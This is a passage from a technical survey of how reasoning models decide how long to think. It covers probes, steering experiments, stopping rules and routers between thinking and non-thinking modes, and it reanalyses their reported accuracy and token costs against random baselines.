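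However, deleting the question removes more than the guess. The model can no longer reread the question or check its work against it. If the software recomputes the remaining activations, the model also loses any difficulty estimate at the end of the prompt. An early difficulty estimate that encouraged checking would therefore produce much the same result.

The other intervention changed the model's guess without changing the question. For each of 500 letter-counting questions with accurate guesses, the team fine-tuned a copy of the model on 50 paraphrases of a false answer, such as a wrong number of letters in the word. Thinking then averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on false statements about other words. For 500 questions with poor guesses, thinking averaged 412 tokens after training on the correct answer, compared with 601 after training on correct statements about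 other words.

This is good evidence that a wrong belief about the answer can prolong thinking. The false-answer result is more convincing, because a model that has just learned the correct answer may also make fewer mistakes while working towards it. The experiment covers only one simple task, and nobody checked whether the false belief also changed the model's difficulty estimate.

A conflicting guess can't fully explain overthinking. On 2 + 3, the guess is presumably 5, yet QwQ-32B-Preview still worked through 13 solutions. Most of the thinking after the first answer also persisted despite the deletion on four of the five datasets.

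### Steering against an early decision

A model may also encode a choice of action before it starts thinking. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the choice between calling an external tool, such as a search function, and responding without one. Linear probes on the last prompt activations predicted this choice with an AUROC above 0.9 for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks.

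The team then subtracted the mean activation for "no tool" from the mean for "tool" and used the difference to steer each model against the choice it had made without steering. At the strongest setting, steering reversed 11 to 79 percent of the choices. The next table shows the length of thinking with steering divided by the length without it.

| Model and direction of push | When2Call, choice reversed | When2Call, choice kept | BFCL, choice reversed | BFCL, choice kept |
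|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, away from tool | 1.38 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3-4B, towards tool | 1.75 | 0.98 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, away from tool | 1.51 | 0.95 | 2.02 | 2.18 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, towards tool | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.16 |

Thinking grew longer in 13 of the 16 groups, and more than doubled in three of them. In one example, the model readily called a tool to find a hair salon without steering. With steering, it raised doubts about whether the user should have named a state as well as a city, wrote almost three times as much, and decided not to call the tool.

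These results resemble Dang's, since thinking gets longer when something pushes against the model's first inclination. But the push here was artificial and very strong, at 12 or 30 times the natural difference between the two groups of prompts, and it continued throughout the thinking. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that vectors from an unrelated true-or-false task never reversed a choice, but they don't report how those vectors affected the length of thinking. They also didn't test pushing the models further towards the choice they were already making. If that lengthened thinking just as much, conflict would not be the reason.

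### Thinking past a correct answer

A model that has a good estimate of a problem's difficulty but doesn't use it would be expected to often keep reasoning after solving the problem, and some models do. Tu and colleagues found that, in the median case, QwQ-32B had a correct answer after 33 percent of its reasoning steps and Qwen3-4B-Thinking after 43 percent. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from earlier probing work that models encode whether an answer is correct but don't reliably use this signal to stop. However, this signal is about the answer, so a model could fail to use it and still use its estimate of the problem's difficulty.

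It is less clear how much accuracy models lose by continuing to reason. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) made models, mostly ones that reason about images, give an answer after every line of reasoning. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by almost 10 percentage points on average. Song and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Thinking answer at sentence boundaries, and found that ideal stopping would raise its accuracy in mathematics by about 8 points and use 54 percent fewer thinking tokens.

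Both calculations use the correct answer to choose where to stop, so they give credit for lucky guesses. A model that guesses randomly among four options, independently at each of five stopping points, has a 76 percent chance of being right at least once. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the main explanation, because models lost correct answers about twice as often on free-form questions as on multiple-choice ones.

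In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) sampled four new continuations from each of 379 points where R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, checked every 512 tokens, first had a correct answer to a MATH500 problem. They chose these points without regard to how the original response ended. Accuracy after continuing was 3.6 percentage points lower than after stopping at once, though at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the correct answer. An ideal stopping rule would have gained 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for the 7B version. On these problems, continuing past a correct answer mostly wastes tokens and seldom leads to a wrong answer.

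Further reasoning can also correct errors. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false hint into the reasoning at 90 of these points, a sentence that announced a mistake and gave a wrong answer. The model was correct only 32 percent of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 94 percent of the time when it could continue, almost as often as without the hint. So extra checking after a conflict is not always overthinking.

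### Why correct chains are often shorter

Correct chains of thought are usually shorter than incorrect ones, which may suggest that long thinking causes errors. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 responses per question from four models. For Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the shortest response to each contest problem was correct 63.4 percent of the time, compared with 28.9 percent for the longest.

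Longer chains of thought are usually less accurate, partly because harder questions lead to both longer thinking and more errors. Hassid and colleagues removed most of this effect by comparing responses to the same question. Another cause remains, because a model can finish once it finds a good approach but otherwise has to keep searching.

In an invented example, a model tries one approach every 1,000 tokens. Each attempt has a 30 percent chance of producing the correct answer, at which point the model stops. After five failures it gives up and answers wrongly. It solves

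$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83 \text{ percent}$$

of problems. Its correct chains average about 2,300 tokens and its wrong ones are all 5,000 tokens long. Yet cutting every chain off at 2,000 tokens would lower accuracy to 51 percent. In this example, length is a consequence of failure, and more thinking always helps.

Something similar happens in real models. Zhou's team found that the 7B model's accuracy among chains still running fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept running improved by 20.0 points, but losing the chains that had finished, most of them correct, lowered the average by 24.4. The same pattern held across six models wherever accuracy among the remaining chains fell, although in one test with a longer limit the improvement was within the margin of error.

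Picking the shortest of several responses can still be a good strategy, because a short chain suggests that the model found a way to solve the problem. This doesn't mean that forcing a long chain to end sooner would make its answer correct.

### Where extra length helps

He and colleagues found that accuracy depends on length mainly for questions that a model solves 25 to 75 percent of the time. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward for correct answers minus a penalty for length. On many questions that the original model had solved 25 to 50 percent of the time, thinking became shorter and accuracy rose. The shorter thinking may not have caused the gain, because the training also rewarded correct answers. In addition, if the original model did poorly on some questions by chance, its accuracy on them would tend to rise on a second test anyway.

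If extra thinking helps mainly on problems a model solves only some of the time, even a perfect estimate of difficulty would not be enough to decide how long to think. A model that thought in proportion to difficulty would think longest about problems it can't solve. It would do better to estimate how much its chance of success would rise with more thinking, which is close to zero both for 2 + 3 and for a problem that is far too hard for it.

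He et al. apply this idea in training without estimating difficulty in advance. For each question, they compare the shorter half of the sampled responses with the longer half, then reward shorter or longer responses depending on which half was more accurate. Models trained this way scored up to 4 points higher than those trained with ordinary GRPO, and Qwen3-4B used up to 37 percent fewer tokens than before training. Rewarding length on every question worked badly because models padded their responses with repetition later in training.

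### Underthinking

Almost all the evidence on underthinking comes from what models write, not from their activations. Wang and colleagues counted 418 percent more switches of approach in wrong responses than in correct ones. *SmartSwitch* (2025) finds that premature switching becomes more common as MATH500 problems get harder. A poor early estimate could produce either result, but a model stuck on a hard problem would also switch often.

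A model that abandons an approach may still reach the answer. *ARBOR* (2026), which tracks the state of the reasoning through long chains, reports that models return to an abandoned branch in between a fifth and seven tenths of cases, depending on the task. When they don't return, they often reach the answer by another path, so abandoning a branch mainly wastes tokens. The exception is when a model leaves a complete, correct solution to try something else. Between a sixth and a third of failed attempts had contained a correct solution, so the model's error in those attempts was failing to stop, not thinking too little.

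The few activation experiments concern switching during the response. *SteadyThought* (2026) describes earlier work that steers a model away from a "switching" vector and towards a "reasoning" one. Its own method instead trains the model to prefer staying with promising lines. Dang's team tested a similar vector, which discourages both reflection and switching, on Chinese letter counting. It shortened responses by more than a third and raised accuracy from 73 to 77 percent. This shows that steering can suppress reflection and switching, but not that a low difficulty estimate causes them. ThinkEdit, which edits attention heads, also used activations from the thinking itself.

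Running a model on the same problem several times would help show whether underthinking comes from a wrong difficulty estimate or from a stopping error. The prompt activations are identical each time, so if the model abandons a good approach on one attempt and pursues it on the next, the estimate it formed while reading the prompt cannot explain the difference. That estimate could still explain why underthinking is more frequent on some problems than on others. To test this, a researcher could take problems with the same success rate and check whether the model gives up early more often on those that a probe rates as easier.

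## Choosing thinking or non-thinking mode from prompt activations

An operator can also use an early estimate without editing the model, by choosing between thinking and non-thinking mode before the response begins. Suppose that the model answers a question correctly with probability $p_T$ when it thinks and $p_N$ when it doesn't, at costs of $c_T$ and $c_N$. Thinking is worth its price when

$$p_T - p_N > \lambda\,(c_T - c_N),$$

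where $\lambda$ is the gain in accuracy that the operator requires for each extra unit of cost. Several teams have trained predictors on activations to estimate one or both of these probabilities.

### Why difficulty is the wrong target

The obvious shortcut is to think about hard questions and answer easy ones directly. But the right target is the gain from thinking, as it is when deciding how long to think, and the Rasch model shows how that gain depends on difficulty. If thinking raises the model's ability from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta$, the gain on a question of difficulty $b$ is

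$$p_T - p_N = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+\Delta-b)}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

The table uses invented values, with $\theta = 0$ and $\Delta = 2$.

| Difficulty $b$ | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points |
| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 points |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 points |

Thinking barely helps on the first and last questions. But a rule that turns on thinking above a fixed difficulty can't include the middle question without also including the last one, which is too hard for the model even with thinking. Questions like that often use the most tokens, because models tend to write more on harder problems.

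$\Delta$ varies with the kind of task, so a rule with two cut-offs, which assumes the same $\Delta$ for every question, may not work. On *GIM*, going from low to medium effort helped recent models most on spatial tasks, by 0.42 on a scale similar to Rasch ability. Going from medium to high added only about 0.1 on those tasks and helped most with logical reasoning. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, reports that thinking made Qwen3.6-27B perform worse when the prompt included one worked example.

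### Predicting success without thinking

*Self-Route* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2025) estimates only $p_N$. The model first writes a brief plan for solving the problem, without calculations or an answer. A linear classifier then reads the activation at the plan's last token and predicts whether non-thinking mode will answer correctly. The classifier worked best on layers about 60 to 80 percent of the way through the network. If the predicted probability is at least $\tau$, the model answers without thinking; otherwise, it thinks first. The activation is not strictly a prompt activation, because the model has already done a little work on the problem.

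The training labels record whether the model answered each question correctly without thinking. The team chose questions ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad problems so that the classifier's training data would include both correct and incorrect answers.

A fair baseline for any such method is a coin flip that thinks about a random share of the questions, with the share set so that average token use is the same. If $a$ stands for accuracy and $t$ for tokens, the coin flip scores

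$$a_N + \frac{t - t_N}{t_T - t_N}\,(a_T - a_N).$$

The next table applies this formula to the results for Qwen3-8B, a single model with both modes. Average tokens are in brackets.

| Benchmark | Never think | Always think | Self-Route | Coin flip, same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.0% (278) | 96.5% (2,050) | 94.3% (333) | 94.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 94.4% (395) | 95.7% (1,346) | 94.4% (428) | 94.4% |
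| MATH500 | 85.6% (1,073) | 97.0% (5,152) | 91.4% (2,376) | 89.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.5% (1,776) | 56.6% (9,474) | 53.6% (8,431) | 55.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% (5,059) | 76.7% (14,849) | 76.7% (13,858) | 71.3% |

The classifier clearly helps on MATH500 and perhaps on AIME's 30 problems, but it does no better than chance on GPQA-Diamond. Because it estimates only $p_N$, it cannot distinguish questions that thinking would solve from questions that neither mode would solve, and it sends both to thinking mode.

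He, Ding and colleagues report that with Self-Route, Qwen3-8B used 54 percent fewer tokens than when it always thinks. The token average weights each benchmark by its number of questions, so GSM8K and ARC dominate it, while the accuracy average weights all benchmarks equally. If both averages weight benchmarks equally, token use falls by 23 percent and accuracy by 2.4 points. The token counts also seem to leave out the plan. With Qwen2.5-7B as the non-thinking model, Self-Route averaged only 16 more tokens on GSM8K than that model alone, although the plan takes 67 tokens.

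The classifier's performance depends heavily on its training questions. When the team trained it only on GSM8K, where non-thinking mode rarely fails, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME fell from 76.7 to 33.3 percent. Choosing the mode at random with the same token use would also score 33.3 percent.

### Predicting the gain from thinking

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkSwitcher*, estimate both probabilities. They gave R1-Distill models a non-thinking mode by adding an empty thinking block to the prompt. For each training question they sampled eight responses in each mode and used the shares of correct responses, $y_N$ and $y_T$, as labels. A small neural network takes an embedding of the question from the reasoning model and predicts both shares. The model thinks when

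$$\hat{y}_T - \hat{y}_N \ge \tau,$$

with $\tau$ between 0.03 and 0.05 in the main tests.

Since the decision depends on the difference, the training loss penalises errors in the difference as well as in each prediction:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\hat{y}_N - y_N)^2 + (\hat{y}_T - y_T)^2\right] + \left[(\hat{y}_T - \hat{y}_N) - (y_T - y_N)\right]^2.$$

Suppose the true rates are 0.5 without thinking and 0.6 with it. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.7 are each off by 0.1 but get the difference right, so the loss is 0.01. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.5 are also each off by 0.1, but they make thinking look harmful, so the loss is 0.05. On the 7B model, the extra term raised the average lead over a coin flip only slightly, from about 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, and doubling the term's weight removed the improvement.

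The following table gives averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. The text classifier is a version of BERT, a small language model, which Liang and colleagues trained to choose the mode from the question's wording.

| Model | Never think | Always think | ThinkSwitcher | Lead over coin flip | Text classifier | Lead over coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.5% (2,120) | 50.5% (8,687) | 48.7% (5,803) | 3.9 points | 45.0% (4,396) | 3.0 points |
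| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.0% (1,079) | 64.6% (7,617) | 62.8% (5,405) | 4.5 points | 60.7% (6,021) | 0.6 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.1% (1,284) | 68.6% (7,098) | 66.9% (5,603) | 4.1 points | 65.0% (5,983) | 0.7 points |

In the two larger models, ThinkSwitcher beats a coin flip by much more than the text classifier does. The text classifier chose thinking mode for every AIME 2025 problem in those models, so it may mainly have recognised what kind of contest a question came from. ThinkSwitcher does more than recognise the source, because on the 7B model it beats a coin flip within every benchmark, by less than one point on GSM8K and MATH500 and by 4 to 8 points on the five harder sets.

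On AIME 2025, ThinkSwitcher cut the 7B model's tokens by 38 percent and its accuracy by only 1.7 points. This is probably because the longest chains of thought come from problems that neither mode solves. ThinkSwitcher predicts how much thinking would improve accuracy, so it can use non-thinking mode on those problems. Self-Route, which cannot identify them, saved only 7 percent of tokens on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-8B. The models and problems differ, but the gap is what one would expect from the two decision rules.

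The prediction takes negligible compute. For the 7B model, the switching network performs about 10 million arithmetic operations per question, compared with about 107 trillion for a response with thinking.

### Choosing among several models and effort levels

Lugoloobi and colleagues use the same trade-off to choose among more than two options. They train a separate probe for each model or effort level $i$ to predict, from that model's prompt activations, the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the most common of five answers will be correct. The router then picks the option with the highest value of

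$$\hat{p}_i - \lambda c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the option's average cost on the training questions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This rule compares probabilities from different probes, so the team first calibrates them by fitting a logistic curve from each probe's raw scores to actual outcomes.

Suppose that option A has a success probability of 0.80 and a cost of 0.1, and option B has a success probability of 0.92 and a cost of 1.0. With $\lambda = 0.2$, A scores $0.80 - 0.02 = 0.78$ and B scores $0.92 - 0.20 = 0.72$, so A is chosen. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the scores are 0.795 and 0.87, so B is chosen. The choice changes at $\lambda = 0.12/0.9 \approx 0.13$, where B's gain in success probability equals its extra cost multiplied by $\lambda$.

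The router chose among R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the models in the next table. Costs are for the whole test set. The oracle picks the cheapest option that gives a correct answer.

| Option | MATH | AIME 2025 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% ($3.28) | 10.0% ($0.04) | 94.5% ($0.43) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% ($4.00) | 40.0% ($0.07) | 90.0% ($0.39) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% ($11.78) | 83.3% ($0.49) | 93.3% ($0.82) |
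| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% ($40.00) | 93.3% ($1.74) | 94.4% ($2.14) |
| Probe router | 92.1% ($12.56) | 93.3% ($1.13) | 94.5% ($0.47) |
| Oracle | 95.7% ($6.44) | 93.3% ($0.55) | 97.8% ($0.42) |

The paper's main result is that, on MATH, the router matches the accuracy of high effort at about 70 percent lower cost. But using medium effort on every question is even cheaper and only 0.7 points less accurate, so most of the saving comes from avoiding high effort. The router's own contribution is easier to see at $\lambda = 0$, where it ignores cost. There it reaches 93.1 percent accuracy for $26.18, which is more accurate than any single option and a third cheaper than high effort.

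On AIME 2025, Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the router saves 37 percent, although the costs they quote, $1.15 against $1.75 for high effort, give 34 percent. The router solved 28 of 30 problems, matching high effort, but solved 26 at a slightly higher $\lambda$. The match could easily be luck, because there are so few problems and success probes are weakest at high effort. On GSM8K, the router has no advantage over always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

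Predicting token use as well as success could improve the rule, which assumes that a given option uses the same average number of tokens on every question. A hard problem may take many times as many tokens as an easy one, and a length probe on the same activations could estimate the number for each question. A router described in *Post-Reasoning* (2026) partly does this. It compares the accuracy and token use of the two modes during training, learns to predict the net benefit of thinking, and turns thinking on only when that benefit is large enough.

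The oracle, like an ideal stopping rule, benefits from lucky answers, so its results overstate how much a better router could gain. If two options each solve a question half the time, independently, the oracle succeeds 75 percent of the time, but a predictor that uses only the prompt can't exceed 50 percent. Taking the majority of five answers reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Simple routers also fall far short of an oracle in work on agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) concludes from eight models and four benchmarks that models cannot yet select the right effort from a task's description. Higher effort often raised the overall success rate, but models failed some tasks at higher effort that they solved at lower effort. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money, perhaps because an agent that thinks less at each step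 can take more steps.

### Mode choice as early exit

Early-exit methods stop a model's thinking once it seems ready to answer. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, treat choosing between thinking and non-thinking mode as the hardest case of early exit, because the decision comes before there is any reasoning to inspect. They put an empty or ready-made thought in the thinking block, such as a statement that the model has finished thinking, and used existing early-exit methods to decide whether to stop there.

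Some methods prompt the model, for example by asking how confident it is or whether the question needs reasoning. Three others use what Tan and colleagues call internal states, but only ProbeConf reads activations. DEER and Entropy force a trial answer and use the output probabilities to measure how certain the model is. The table shows how many percentage points each method's accuracy on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was above or below that of choosing the mode at random with the same token use. It omits AIME, where one problem is worth more than three points.

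| Method | What it uses | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeConf | Activations | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| DEER | Probabilities of a trial answer | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Entropy | Probabilities of a trial answer | +0.5 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| Dynasor-CoT | Consistency of prompted answers | +1.0 | +1.2 | −2.8 |
| PromptConf | Stated confidence | +0.5 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
| Pre-Judge | Model's opinion on whether to think | +0.6 | +0.2 | −3.0 |

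Tan and colleagues conclude that internal information is generally better than prompting for choosing the mode, though unstable. Their GPQA-Diamond results support this, but on mathematics the internal methods largely kept accuracy high by using thinking mode for most of the questions. At equal token use, neither the internal methods nor the prompting methods have a clear lead there. All of these results overstate how well the internal methods perform, because the team picked the thresholds by hand after seeing how each one performed.

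ProbeConf may do badly here because its probe predicts whether an intermediate answer is correct, and no such answer exists before thinking starts. ThinkSwitcher's network learns the success rates of both modes directly. But on the same 7B model, ThinkSwitcher's lead on GSM8K and MATH500 is also less than one point, so these benchmarks may leave little room for improvement.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets, so one set on mathematics questions would produce very different behaviour on science questions. For the 7B model, ProbeConf's predicted probabilities differed from actual success rates by an average of 0.13 on MATH500 and 0.53 on GPQA-Diamond.

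The methods did better on the 1.5B model, where all of them beat choosing a mode at random as the threshold varied. On the 32B model, the choice of mode made little difference because the two modes had similar accuracy and often produced responses of similar length.

### Prompts, routers and second attempts

*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of choosing a mode on newer models. The first is a prompt that tells the model to judge the difficulty and set its own depth of thinking within a single response. The second is a router that chooses a mode before the response starts; in the untrained version, the model itself classifies the question in a short preliminary call. The third is to start without thinking and switch if the model seems uncertain. Here, the model completes its first answer, and if too many tokens had uncertain predictions, the software discards that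 answer and starts again in thinking mode.

The table gives averages for Qwen3.5-9B over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Strategy | Without training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Always think | 40.9% (16,400) | – |
| Never think | 42.4% (5,500) | – |
| Prompt | 47.6% (12,400) | 47.9% (8,500) |
| Router | 44.1% (14,300) | 44.6% (5,000) |
| Second attempt if uncertain | 45.8% (21,200) | 44.9% (14,100) |

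Prompting gives the best accuracy, and the trained router uses the fewest tokens. The router's results on AIME 2025 are a little surprising. It solved more problems than either thinking or non-thinking mode but averaged only 7,100 tokens, compared with 23,100 for thinking mode and 12,800 for non-thinking mode. Since training left the model itself unchanged, the router must have often picked whichever mode happened to be shorter or relied heavily on the capped thinking budgets it could also select.

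In programming, where second attempts seem to help most, answers written without thinking account for most of the gain. Compared with always thinking, second attempts scored 13.9 points higher and never thinking scored 11.8 points higher. Thinking mode may have done badly on code partly because the team capped responses at 32,768 tokens and always took the most probable next token, which can make a model repeat itself endlessly.

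The best strategy also depends on the model. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was most accurate when it never thought, scoring 18.7 percent compared with 11.8 percent with thinking. Seed-OSS-36B was most accurate when it always thought, scoring 51.5 percent compared with 27.0 percent without thinking. A router has to learn these differences separately for each model.

*HRBench* also gives a real example of hopeless questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the untrained router sent 93 percent of questions to thinking mode but scored 52.0 percent, slightly below both fixed modes. Ning and colleagues explain that the model often failed in either mode, so routing could not help.

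*HRBench* lists Self-Route and ThinkSwitcher among the trained routers but tests neither. The routers it tests use the text rather than a separate probe on activations. Activation methods have beaten a small text classifier in ThinkSwitcher's tests and some prompting methods in Tan's, but none of these studies compares them with reinforcement-trained routers or second attempts on the same model. *HRBench*'s prompting result sets a demanding standard because prompting needs no probe, labels or access to activations.

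### Reasoning in non-thinking mode

All these methods save less than they could because a model in non-thinking mode often reasons in its answer instead. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a language model classified 92 to 100 percent of Qwen3's non-thinking responses as containing reasoning, depending on the benchmark and model size. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B averaged 11,395 tokens with thinking and 4,062 without, a saving of 64 percent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, averaged 1,729 tokens. If Qwen3-8B's non-thinking answers had been that short, the saving would have been 85 percent.

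Some of the extra text is useful, since Qwen3-8B solved 24.0 percent of the problems with thinking switched off, while the conventional model solved only 6.7 percent. These are different models, but *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of suppressing visible reasoning within the same models. With thinking switched off, 99.9 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's responses to open-ended questions still contained an explicit reasoning step. Strict instructions to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only responses from almost zero to about 40 percent across five models, and accuracy fell by about 15 points.

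Some models can use more tokens on hard problems in non-thinking mode than in thinking mode. Tan and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 13,933 tokens on AIME 2025 when a ready-made thought replaced its thinking, and 11,155 when it thought normally. Its accuracy was also lower with the ready-made thought, at 60.0 percent against 66.7 percent. They suggest that the model restarts its reasoning in the answer when it cannot reason in the thinking block. For such a model, $c_T - c_N$ is negative on these problems, and a router that counted only tokens inside the thinking block would wrongly choose non-thinking mode as the one that uses fewer tokens.

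Training can separate the modes better. Wang, Yang and colleagues recommend first teaching a model to reason, then training it on both modes, with different questions for each and a somewhat larger share of non-thinking examples. Their method shortened non-thinking answers on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens under standard training to 585, without lowering accuracy in either mode. After such training, an existing router would need new labels and length estimates, because both the accuracy and the length of non-thinking answers can change.
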